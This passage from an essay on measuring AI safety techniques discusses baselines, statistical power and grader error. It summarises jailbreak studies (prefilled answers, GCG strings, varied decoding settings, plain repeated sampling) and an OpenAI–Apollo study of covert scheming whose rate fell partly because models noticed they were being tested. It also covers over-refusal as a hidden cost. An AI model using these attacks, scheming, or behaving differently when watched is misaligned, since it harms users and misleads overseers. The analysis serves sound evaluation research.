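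| Overlap | The relative reduction falls overall but not within each type | The original gain returns |
| Interference | The relative reduction falls within some types, or the model fails on prompts it used to handle safely | The original gain returns |
| Over-estimation | The relative reduction is smaller than the first study reported, with no new failures | The gain is smaller than first reported |

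Circuit breakers achieved similar relative reductions on Mistral and Llama-3, which by this guide suggests that limited headroom is the main reason for Llama-3's smaller gain in percentage points. A rise like Qwen3-4B's suggests interference, since neither limited headroom nor overlap can raise a rate.

The table makes overlap and interference look easier to separate than they are, because some "hard" failures are harder to prevent than others. If earlier training had removed the 2 points of hard failures that were easiest to prevent, the technique might prevent only 5% of the remaining 8 points instead of 10%. That would look like interference, but it would be overlap within a category that was too broad. New failures are better evidence of interference, provided that researchers sample several replies to each prompt, because a model that answers a prompt harmfully one time in twenty can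 seem to gain or lose a failure by chance.

### When earlier training missed the behaviour

If earlier training never dealt with a behaviour, a new technique that targets it overlaps little with that training, even on a model that seems very safe. The safety-trained Llama-2 almost never complied with Qi and colleagues' plainly worded harmful instructions, so it had almost no room to improve by that measure. They fine-tuned it on 256 harmful requests. In half the cases, they placed the start of a harmful answer before the refusal, so that the model practised refusing after it had begun to comply. They also mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

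After this training, supplying the first five tokens of a harmful answer succeeded 2.8% of the time instead of 42.1%. With 40 tokens supplied, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The training helped less against GCG, which adds a computer-optimised string to the request. GCG's success rate on the same instructions fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The largest drop, from 84.3% to 1.0% on one set of requests, came against an attack that the new examples did not imitate. In this attack, the attacker varies the settings for choosing each word until a harmful reply appears. Qi and colleagues attribute this attack's success to the same weakness, because unusual settings can make the model skip its opening refusal. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness dropped slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5, and the model remained vulnerable to deliberate fine-tuning on harmful data.

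OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found a similarly large gain on production models in September 2025. They studied scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, for example by withholding or distorting information. They used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts. According to eWeek's *AI Might ‘Scheme’ Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research*, the rate of this behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, a relative reduction of about 97% in each.

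The o4-mini model started from nearly the same rate as the production model in the invented example, 8.7% compared with 9%, but it improved by 8.4 points instead of 1.7. Both o3 and o4-mini had already been through OpenAI's full training, so the comparator was not weak. The most likely explanation is that this training had done little about covert behaviour, though the rates alone can't confirm it.

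The measured gain may still be larger than the real one. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, and that the researchers showed this awareness itself lowered the rate of scheming. Some of the improvement may therefore appear only in tests and not in ordinary use, and a lower scheming rate on the same tests would not show how much.

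## Which comparator shows what a technique adds?

OpenAI and Apollo Research compared o3 and o4-mini after anti-scheming training with the versions OpenAI had already trained. A company deciding whether to add a technique to its current model needs that kind of comparison. Other comparators can give a very different gain for the same trained model. Suppose a finished model, trained with a new technique, fails on 2% of test prompts. The table shows how its gain depends on the comparator (all figures are invented).

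| Comparator | Comparator's failure rate | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A helpful-only model | 60% | 58 points | 97% |
| The company's previous release | 20% | 18 points | 90% |
| The current production model without the technique | 4% | 2 points | 50% |
| The current production model with the best existing defence instead | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 20% |

All four reductions are arithmetically correct. The 97% reduction mostly reflects safety training the company already had. The 50% reduction is what the technique adds to the model now in use, and the last row shows that an existing defence would have achieved three quarters of that gain.

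### What each comparison can show

| Comparator | What the comparison can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained or helpful-only model | Whether the technique can reduce harmful outputs at all | How much it adds to other safety training |
| Older release | Whether the new model is safer than the old one | Which of the changes made it safer |
| Current production model without the technique | What the technique adds to the model in use | Whether any extra training would have done the same |
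| The same model after an equal amount of unrelated training | Whether the content of the training matters | Whether a cheaper method would work as well |
| The same model with a plain safety instruction in its prompt | Whether the training does more than a simple request | Whether it beats a purpose-built defence |
| The same model with the best existing defence | Whether the technique is better than what is already available | Whether the two would work better together |

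Unrelated training belongs on the list of comparators because extra training can change a model whatever it contains. Ettinger and colleagues saw this while choosing data for Olmo 3. They started with 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 examples from one other category at a time. Adding safety data raised the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality, from 19.0 to 33.0. Adding multilingual data instead raised it to 30.2, so most of the rise with safety data probably came from having more varied examples. Baines and colleagues trained their control models on unrelated text because of this general effect of extra training.

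However, a control with unrelated training can also be a weak baseline. In Qi and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on harmless conversation summaries raised Llama-2's harmful-output rate by about 22 points. Compared with such a control, a technique that left the rate unchanged would appear to lower it by about 22 points. Researchers therefore also need to compare the technique with the untouched model.

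Adding a safety instruction to the prompt takes almost no effort, so a training technique has to work better than that to be worth the trouble. Tice and colleagues' documents easily did, because describing the comparison model as harmless in its system prompt lowered its misalignment rate by only 1.4 points. Other changes to the prompt are much harder to beat. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attacks still succeeded 30.3% of the time after MUSE training, but only 2.3% of the time with the single demonstration. MUSE's 46-point gain over the undefended model is therefore weak evidence that anyone should use it. However, the inventors of the single demonstration ran both tests, and researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. A poorly tuned existing defence is a weak baseline, like the badly run solvers in the fluid-flow papers.

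### Comparing with an older release

Companies change many things between releases, which may include the architecture, the amount of pretraining data, the post-training and the filters. The improvement over the previous release includes the effects of all these changes, not only the technique's. In the invented case, the previous release failed on 20% of prompts and the current model would have failed on 4% without the technique, so 16 of the 18 points of improvement would have happened anyway.

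OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down certain requests, with safe-completion training, which aims to make the reply itself safe. In a controlled experiment, OpenAI trained two models similar to o4-mini with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training. They differed only in the kind of safety training. OpenAI also compared two production models, o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. Those models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability.

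The paper reports broadly similar patterns in both comparisons. This makes it more plausible that safe-completion training caused some of the difference between the production models, but it doesn't show how much. On the biosafety prompts in OpenAI's system card, for example, GPT-5 Thinking's rate of harmful outputs was less than half of o3's, and safe-completion training may account for most of that difference or very little. The controlled pair compares one kind of safety training with another, so it can show which is the better choice but not what the new kind would add to the old.

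The same problem arises when researchers compare their model with other companies' models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an automated agent that fine-tunes a model to fix a given safety failure, and reports that it outperformed both other models and simpler methods that don't adapt to the failure. The comparison with simpler methods is evidence for the agent, but the comparison with other models also depends on everything else that went into them.

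### When attack success rates are comparable

Even with the right comparator, two attack success rates may measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons fail for this reason. They treat a measured rate as an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack succeeds. That probability depends on the attacker's goals and resources, and on what counts as success.

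They give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the two underlying probabilities be worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients it had. The second, measurement validity, requires that the measured rates accurately estimate those probabilities.

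Attack studies often break the coherence condition by counting success differently for the attacks they compare. Huang and colleagues, for instance, reported that their attack, which varies the word-choice settings, succeeded on 89% of prompts against a Llama-2 model, compared with 31% for GCG. They generated 392 replies to each prompt for their own attack and kept the one that an automatic scorer rated most harmful, but they took only one reply for GCG. If a single reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

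Chouldechova and colleagues then showed that repetition alone can be a strong attack. They sent plain harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-chat 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies set high, and succeeded at least once on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model, under a somewhat different grader. The jailbreak study's baseline, one attempt at each plain request, was far too weak. Safety-training papers can make the opposite mistake. If a developer tested the old model with 50 attempts per prompt and the new one with a single attempt, the new model would appear safer even if the two were identical.

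Their worked case for measurement validity concerns the grader. Let *α* be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful replies that the grader flags, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. The expected measured rate is then

TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

In one example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the grader correctly classifies 80% of the replies from each, but its mistakes differ. It flags 76% of the harmful replies and 16% of the harmless ones from the first system, compared with 90% of the harmful replies and 30% of the harmless ones from the second. The measured attack success rates are 46% and 60%, so two equally safe systems appear to be 14 points apart. If the true rate were 2% for both, the measured rates would be about 17% and 31%.

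Safety training often changes the style of a model's replies, so a grader may well make different mistakes on the trained model and its comparator. Chouldechova and colleagues mention an earlier study in which graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one but rarely made this error with other models. They recommend checking the grader's accuracy separately for each system.

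The prompts can also be invalid. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included questions such as how adult websites' paid subscriptions work, and only one of its ten prompts about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's rules. Harmless prompts inflate the comparator's failure rate, so a technique that teaches the model to refuse them appears to improve safety when it has only made the model more cautious.

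### Adding, removing and crossing

An add-in experiment tests whether a company should start using a technique. The company keeps its current training pipeline, test prompts and grader constant. It trains one model with this pipeline and another with the technique inserted at the stage where it would normally go. The model without the technique gets the same amount of ordinary training in its place. Both models answer the same prompts, and the difference between their failure rates is the technique's added effect. Irpan and colleagues ran a version that takes less compute, applying consistency training to Gemini 2.5 Flash after Google's own training. That version can't show whether the gain would last through later training stages.

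A leave-out experiment tests whether a company can stop using a technique. The company removes the technique from its pipeline, reruns every later stage, and tests the original and new models on the same prompts. Any increase in the failure rate is what the technique was contributing.

If nothing else in the pipeline changes, testing a technique by adding it or by removing it compares the same two models. But companies keep adding techniques, and a later one may prevent the same failures as an earlier one. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time without techniques A and B, 3% with either one and 2.5% with both. Adding A to the original pipeline lowers the failure rate by 7 percentage points. Once B is also in use, removing A raises the rate by only half a point, and so does removing B. A company that dropped both techniques because of these two results would be back at 10%, which it could have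 found out only by testing their removal together.

A two-by-two experiment can show how the technique interacts with production-level tuning. Researchers make four versions of one pretrained model: one with only the technique, one with only the tuning, one with both, and one with neither. The figures below are invented.

| | Without production tuning | With production tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Without the technique | 60% | 4% |
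| With the technique | 30% | 2% |

The technique cuts the failure rate by 30 percentage points without the tuning and by 2 with it, which is a large interaction. But it halves the failure rate in both cases, so there is no interaction when the effect is measured as a ratio.

Now suppose the technique had lowered the untuned model's rate to 15%. Its relative reduction would be 75% without the tuning and 50% with it, which would suggest overlap. If it had lowered that rate only to 45%, the relative reduction would be 25% without the tuning and 50% with it, and the technique would seem to be best at preventing the failures that the tuning doesn't prevent. In percentage points, the technique appears to do much less for the tuned model in all three cases. Researchers who report an interaction therefore need to state the scale they used, and preferably all four rates.

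Neuwinger and colleagues came close to this design in their experiments on Apertus, where they gave the same safety training to the pretrained and released versions of one model. On PolyTox, only the pretrained model improved, and the interaction is large on either scale.

The order of training matters too, because a technique could do well at one stage and badly at another. Neuwinger and colleagues added their data after the other training, while Tice and colleagues added their documents before it.

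### Running these experiments on open models

Outside researchers can rerun a public pipeline such as Olmo 3's, which comes with its training code, but not a company's private one. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), which uses these models for another purpose, lists pretrained, SFT, DPO and final versions of Olmo models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Anyone can download them.

The published data make a leave-out experiment possible. About 90,000 of the 2.27 million SFT examples for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think concern safety, as do about 12,000 of the 200,000 pairs of replies used for DPO. A researcher could replace these with ordinary examples, rerun training from SFT onward and compare the result with the released model. This would not require repeating the pretraining, which took about 47 of the 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues spent training the 32-billion-parameter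 version.

Comparing the released models from before and after the SFT stage would not isolate the effect of the safety data, because the stage also teaches mathematics, coding and instruction-following.

Ettinger and colleagues ran a two-by-two experiment crossing DPO with reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter Think model. They measured ability rather than safety. The figures are average scores over ten tests, and higher is better.

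| | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Without DPO | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| With DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

On average, DPO added 2.6 points without reinforcement learning and 2.2 with it, so its gain was almost fully additive. The effect varied more on individual tests. With reinforcement learning, DPO's gain of 2.7 points on a set of logic puzzles became a loss of 0.2, while its gain on difficult science questions grew from 2.8 points to 7.5. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of this variation may be noise. The reinforcement learning data also differed slightly, because the researchers filtered out problems that each starting model could already solve.

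A similar table for harmful outputs would be valuable, but its results would depend on which Olmo model the researchers used. On the developers' own safety tests, where 100 is the best score, the finished 7-billion-parameter Think model scores 70.7 and the Instruct model scores 87.6. Although both come from the same pretrained model, a new technique would have more than twice as much room to improve the score on Think. Both probably had less safety training than a leading company's model gets, so the results would be only a partial guide to production models.

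### The comparators in a study of automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used several comparators, which support different claims. (An earlier version on Anthropic's blog was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.) They had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents trained a small model with each method for about 30 minutes, saw its scores on several safety tests and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

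The main comparator was the same small model before this training. The models were open and instruction-tuned, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each kind of failure, the researchers considered only models that scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on every safety test, where 1 is perfect, and chose the one with the most room to improve. They chose weak baselines deliberately and gave a sensible reason, which was that the agents could produce little measurable improvement on a test the model already nearly passed.

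For all ten kinds of failure, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the agents can find methods that work on models with plenty of failures. It doesn't show what those methods would add to a production model, or whether they are better than carefully tuned existing methods.

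The study also compared the agents with 28 researchers experienced in AI safety, who contributed 30 ideas and had up to eight hours for each. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score on deception, while the researchers closed 20%. But the researchers never saw any results and couldn't revise their ideas, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that taking the best of so many noisy scores biases the figure upwards, and they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. A fairer comparison would give people the same chance to test and revise their ideas.

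Another of their comparisons was better matched. They ran 30 searches that started from a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, using the same failures and models for both. The two groups did about equally well, which supports the narrower claim that starting from a human idea gave the agents no measurable advantage.

The experiment closest to production used Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial safety training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

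This experiment uses the released model as a target to match, so it tests whether the new data could replace most of Anthropic's safety training. On this audit, the data nearly could, but the agent was optimising for the audit itself, and the researchers caution that the finding doesn't apply to alignment in general. They also didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. To find out what the 2,400 examples add, Anthropic would have to train the released model on them and compare the result with the original released model.

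### Equal over-refusal

A fair comparison holds over-refusal equal or reports it alongside the rate of harmful outputs. Suppose a technique cuts harmful outputs from 4% to 2% but raises over-refusal from 3% to 9%. It prevents 20 harmful answers per thousand harmful requests and causes 60 extra refusals per thousand harmless ones. Most requests are harmless, so the extra refusals could affect far more people.

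In one experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents spent a week improving GLM-4-32B, a larger open model, on ten safety measures at once. The researchers rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original model. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 failed this over-refusal check. The best accepted version scored 21.6 on a scale where 100 means closing the whole gap on every measure. The highest-scoring version reached 48.0 but failed the over-refusal check. Without that check, the study could have reported a gain more than twice as large.

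Researchers can equalise over-refusal, the share of harmless requests each model refuses, by adjusting the amount of refusal data or by giving the comparator a safety instruction. If the instruction brings the production model to the same 9% over-refusal and 2% harmful outputs as the model trained with the technique, the technique has added nothing beyond what the instruction achieves.

### The case for weak baselines

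Weak baselines are still useful for studying how a technique works. When Qi and colleagues forced pretrained Llama-2 to begin its answers with a refusal, they could attribute the whole drop in harmful answers to those opening words, because the model had no safety training. The safety-trained version already refused nearly all of these requests, so the same experiment on it would have shown almost no drop.

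Tests against a weak baseline also need far fewer prompts. Researchers need about a dozen prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 4% to 2% takes about 1,100, and detecting a fall from 2.5% to 2% takes about 14,000, assuming each model answers a separate set. With a weak baseline, a small team can try dozens of ideas for the cost of testing one properly on a production model.

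Most researchers also have no access to production training. If journals and conferences accepted only results from full production pipelines, a few companies would do nearly all the research on safety training, and outsiders would find it harder to check their claims.

However, testing on a weak baseline can lead researchers to reject techniques that would work on other models. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, in-context defence barely helped Vicuna against one attack but completely stopped the same attack on Llama-2.

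A gain over a weak baseline can't show that a technique will help a production model, or by how much, because the technique may overlap or interfere with the production training. It also can't show that the technique beats existing defences unless the researchers tested those too. Even the ranking of several techniques on the same weak model may not hold. Tice and colleagues found that post-training changed which of their versions did best.

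## How should a gain be measured when harmful outputs are rare?

A company's current production model is the right baseline for a new technique, but using it means measuring the difference between two very small rates. The same gain can look large or negligible depending on whether it is reported in percentage points, as a ratio of rates or as a ratio of odds. Chance can hide a real gain if the test has too few prompts, and even occasional grading mistakes can hide one too.

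### Three ways to state the same gain

Medical researchers often use the odds ratio alongside absolute and relative reduction. The odds of a harmful output are the number of harmful outputs for each safe one, or *p*/(1 − *p*). A rate of 60% gives odds of 1.5, and a rate of 5% gives odds of about 0.053. The odds ratio divides the odds with the technique by the odds without it:

OR = [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)]

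A technique with no effect has an odds ratio of 1. The table shows what would happen if a technique had an odds ratio of 0.2 on every model.

| Rate without the technique | Rate with it | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 23.1% | 36.9 points | 62% |
| 5% | 1.04% | 3.96 points | 79% |
| 0.5% | 0.10% | 0.40 points | 80% |

The odds ratio is the same in every row, but the absolute gain almost vanishes while the relative gain grows. When harmful outputs are rare, the odds and the rate are almost equal, so the relative reduction approaches 1 − OR, which here is 80%. The choice between the two ratios therefore hardly matters on a production model, but it matters a good deal when one of the models fails often. Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011), in *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, warn that an odds ratio can greatly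 overstate the ratio of rates when the outcome occurs in more than 10% of cases. Of the 193 medical trials they examined with a yes-or-no main outcome, only 24 reported an odds ratio, but in five of those it differed from the ratio of rates by more than 100%.

Like the relative reduction, the odds ratio doesn't show how many harmful outputs the training prevents. The share of headroom closed doesn't either, because it equals the relative reduction when the lowest possible rate is zero.

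### Does either ratio carry over to another model?

Predicting a technique's effect on a production model from its effect on an undefended one requires a measure that stays the same when the starting rate of harmful outputs changes. Medical statisticians call such a measure portable, and they disagree about whether one exists.

Doi and colleagues (2022), in *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk*, argue that the odds ratio, unlike the ratio of rates, doesn't depend on the starting risk. They want it to replace the ratio of rates in clinical research, with the final result converted back into risks so that people can understand it. Part of the reason is that rates stop at 100%, so, as *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) notes, one ratio of rates can't hold across studies with very different starting risks, while one odds ratio can. For example, Qwen3-4B's rate rose nearly sixfold after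 attention-based consistency training, from 4.3% to 24.7%, and the same multiple would take Gemma-3-4B's 41.7% to an impossible 239%. This objection is weaker for a technique that works, because dividing a rate by five always leaves it between 0% and 100%.

In *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"* (2021), Xiao, Chu and colleagues argue that Doi and colleagues' reasoning is circular because it assumes a model in which the odds ratio is constant and then shows that the odds ratio is portable in that model. Xiao and colleagues checked how the odds ratio and the risk ratio varied with starting risk in 20,198 meta-analyses (pooled results of several trials) from the Cochrane database of medical reviews. The more stable ratio differed between settings, and neither was portable everywhere. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) collects other views, including advice to assume a roughly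 constant ratio of rates unless there is evidence against it, and a warning that no measure may be portable.

The comparisons of weakly and strongly tuned models offer some evidence about which ratio is more stable for safety techniques, a question arithmetic can't settle. The next table uses those models' average attack success rates to show how many times smaller the rate and the odds became with each defence.

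| Defence | Models (higher starting rate first) | Rate divided by | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | 7.8, 10 | 30, 16 |
| SafeDecoding | Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B | 22, 15 | 129, 16 |
| Safety-neuron tuning | Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B | 15, 40 | 40, 50 |
| MUSE | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.5, 2.7 | 7.6, 4.0 |
| Single demonstration | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33, 19 | 140, 31 |

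The relative reduction in rate was more stable than the odds ratio in all of the five pairs except safety-neuron tuning. SafeDecoding's effect carried over almost intact when measured by relative reduction (96% and 94%), but it was eight times weaker on Llama-2 when measured by odds. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and averaging over several attacks distorts the odds ratio in particular.

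The distortion occurs because odds ratios don't average the way rates do, which statisticians call non-collapsibility. Suppose half of a test's prompts succeed 90% of the time and half succeed 10% of the time, and a defence has an odds ratio of 0.2 on both kinds. The two rates fall to 64.3% and 2.2%, so the overall rate falls from 50% to 33.2%. The odds ratio for the whole test is then 0.5, although it was 0.2 for every prompt. Doi and colleagues reply that this is expected behaviour and not a bias, but it still makes a single odds ratio for a mixed set of attacks hard to interpret. By contrast, a relative reduction that is the same for every kind of prompt is also the same overall.

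Both sides of the medical debate want readers to see the actual risks. Xiao and colleagues recommend reporting how an effect varies with the starting risk, which for a safety technique means giving each model's result beside its starting rate. The counts are the most useful thing to publish, because readers can calculate every other measure and its uncertainty from them. On 440 prompts, a fall from 15 harmful answers to 10 is a one-third reduction, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a 70% fall to a 47% rise. A fall from 240 to 160 is also a one-third reduction, but its interval runs only from a 23% fall to a 43% fall.

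### How many prompts does it take?

The number of prompts needed to detect a given relative reduction is roughly inversely proportional to the starting rate. The table shows how many prompts give an 80% chance of detecting a halved rate at the 5% significance level. The figures in the third column apply when each model answers its own set of prompts. Those in the last column apply when both models answer the same prompts and the technique removes half the failures without causing new ones.

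| Rate without the technique | Rate with it | Prompts per model, separate sets | Prompts, same set, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 79 | about 40 |
| 4% | 2% | 1,140 | about 400 |
| 0.4% | 0.2% | 11,700 | about 4,000 |

Testing both models on the same prompts helps because a researcher can then use the exact McNemar test, which ignores prompts where both models failed or both passed. If the technique made no difference, each remaining prompt would be equally likely to favour either model. Five out of five in the technique's favour gives *p* = 0.06 and six out of six gives *p* = 0.03, so at least six prompts must improve to reach the usual 0.05 threshold, even if none get worse. Real results are less one-sided because models' replies vary at random and some prompts will favour the model without the technique by chance.

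The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) uses this test to compare GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant on eight kinds of disallowed content. The share of safe outputs fell in six of them, but OpenAI marked only two of the falls as significant and described the models as comparable on the rest. One significant fall, on sexual content, was from 0.857 to 0.806. A larger fall on hate, from 0.904 to 0.827, was not significant, and readers can't see why because the card gives no counts.

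The extremism result suggests that these sets may be small. GPT-5.3 Instant scored a perfect 1.000 and its successor 0.943, a failure rate of 5.7%, but the change was not significant. Because the older model had no failures, six failures by the newer one would have been enough for significance at the 5% level. If OpenAI used that level and graded one reply per conversation, the newer model had at most five failures, and the set contained fewer than 90 conversations. A set of that size can't show that two models are equally safe, because it may be too small to detect a difference.

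Rates in ordinary use are lower still. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-5.5 write new final replies to conversations representative of recent ChatGPT traffic. It estimated that about 0.056% of turns would be marked as potentially breaking its harassment policy, before any filters outside the model are applied. Detecting a halving of that rate would take about 84,000 turns per model if each model were tested on a separate sample. OpenAI has enough traffic for that, but an academic group doesn't. OpenAI also calls the method experimental and says its estimates are sometimes significantly biased, which a larger sample wouldn't correct.

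### The same training can produce different models

More prompts can't remove the differences between training runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured these differences by fine-tuning two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two sets of harmless questions and answers. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which determine chance elements of training, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. Including extra runs on answers written by the Llama model, this produced 150 saved models, each of which they tested on the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts.

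Fine-tuning on the original answers raised the harmful-output rate substantially in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, the Llama model's rate after four passes through one dataset was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. That difference combines variation from training with variation from the randomness of the replies. Scores also varied when the researchers tested the same model five times, and they varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

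These models failed far more often than a production model does, so we can't infer from them how much a 1% failure rate would vary between seeds. Even so, comparing one training run with a technique to one run without it can't separate the technique's effect from variation between seeds. Several of the experiments on early training, including most of Baines and colleagues', had one run per condition. Their largest effects, of 30 points or more, are probably too large to be explained by the choice of seed, but it could explain a difference of 2 points.

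### What does a score of zero show?

A model that fails on none of *n* prompts may still have a failure rate above zero. If its true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*). That chance is 5% when *np* is about 3, so the upper 95% confidence bound on *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A perfect score on 440 prompts is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.7% on similar prompts.

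The rule assumes independent trials, but test designers often write many prompts from the same template, and a model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others safely too. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With 25 prompts per group and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

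In the extreme case, an evaluation repeats a single prompt. A thousand runs of Anthropic's blackmail scenario without a failure would put a tight bound on the failure rate in that scenario, but almost none on the rate in a different one. Published results can also mix counts of prompts with counts of replies. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from the report on Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and found that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of them, which implies a rate per prompt of between 0.3% and 3.1%. But it sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. The rate per reply is more useful because users receive replies, but readers can't calculate it from the report.

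### What can a clean test prove?

Kaur's paper, from July 2026, turns the rule of three into a guide for planning tests. It treats a clean result as evidence between two hypotheses: that the model has an elevated failure rate *p*ᵤ, or that it has an acceptable rate *p*ₛ, which is a fraction *r* of the first. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio, the probability of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

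Λ₀ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ

Passing AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, without a failure does little to show whether a model's rate of harmful outputs is 0.1% or 0.05%. The model would pass every request 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% of the time at the lower one. After seeing this result, someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should lower the chance of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%.

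To make the likelihood ratio as small as some threshold *τ*, a tester needs

*n* ≥ ln *τ* / ln[(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)] ≈ −ln *τ* / [*p*ᵤ(1 − *r*)]

prompts. For a tenfold shift in the odds towards the lower of two rates, one half the other, this comes to 458 prompts if the higher rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1% and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. Turning the formula round gives the lowest rate that a test of feasible size *N* can handle, *p*ₘᵢₙ ≈ −ln *τ* / [*N*(1 − *r*)]. With 100,000 prompts, even a twofold shift is out of reach below about 1.4 failures per 100,000.

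The threshold should depend on the stakes. Kaur sets it at 1/(*L* × *O*₀), where *L* is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a release unnecessarily, and *O*₀ is the prior odds that the model is unsafe. A regulator who set *L* at 100 and started from even odds would need 915 prompts for a harm with a 1% rate and 92,097 for one with a 0.01% rate.

Kaur concludes that common tests are adequate for frequent harms but far too small for rare ones. Kaur also claims that, above a certain rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. At a rate of 1%, we would expect about five failures in 520 prompts under the elevated hypothesis and about half as many under the acceptable one, so a single failure, like a clean result, favours the safer hypothesis.

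Showing that a technique lowered a model's failure rate takes more prompts than showing that the rate is low. A model with a 1% failure rate would almost never pass all 520 AdvBench prompts, so a perfect score is good evidence that the rate on such prompts is below 1%. But the same prompts give only a 23% chance of detecting that a technique halved the rate from 1% to 0.5%. Kaur calculated this chance for eight test suites of 250 to 2,100 items, and it ranged from 15% to 59%. Reaching 80% would take 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided statistical test, which checks only for an improvement, or 4,670 with a two-sided one. At a starting rate of 8%, half the suites were large enough to reach 80%.

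These figures assume separate prompts for each model, so they overstate how many prompts a paired comparison needs. The suites also measure different things. As Kaur acknowledges, one tests over-refusal and another is a multiple-choice quiz. The failure rates are assumed, not measured on these suites.

Skilled attackers can learn more from fewer trials. If a red-team campaign would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. If it would break 85% of acceptable models too, its failure would be little evidence of whether the model is unsafe or acceptable. These percentages are illustrative, and to estimate the real ones, a developer would have to run the campaign on a model known to be unsafe and one known to be acceptable. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it includes,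 because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones.

Kaur also reviewed nine documents published by AI developers between 2023 and 2025 and found only one result with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the documents gave the information about related prompts that readers would need to interpret such counts. Kaur describes this review as preliminary. The mathematics is old, as Kaur notes, so the paper's main contribution is to show how easily developers could report what their tests can detect.

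### When most of the flagged replies are mistakes

All these calculations assume a perfect grader. A good grader might catch 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flag 1% of safe ones. The table uses Chouldechova and colleagues' formula to calculate the rates this grader would measure for three techniques that each halve the true rate of harmful outputs.

| True rates | Measured rates | True reduction | Measured reduction |
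|---|---|---|---|
| 40% → 20% | 36.6% → 18.8% | 50% | 49% |
| 4% → 2% | 4.56% → 2.78% | 50% | 39% |
| 0.4% → 0.2% | 1.36% → 1.18% | 50% | 13% |

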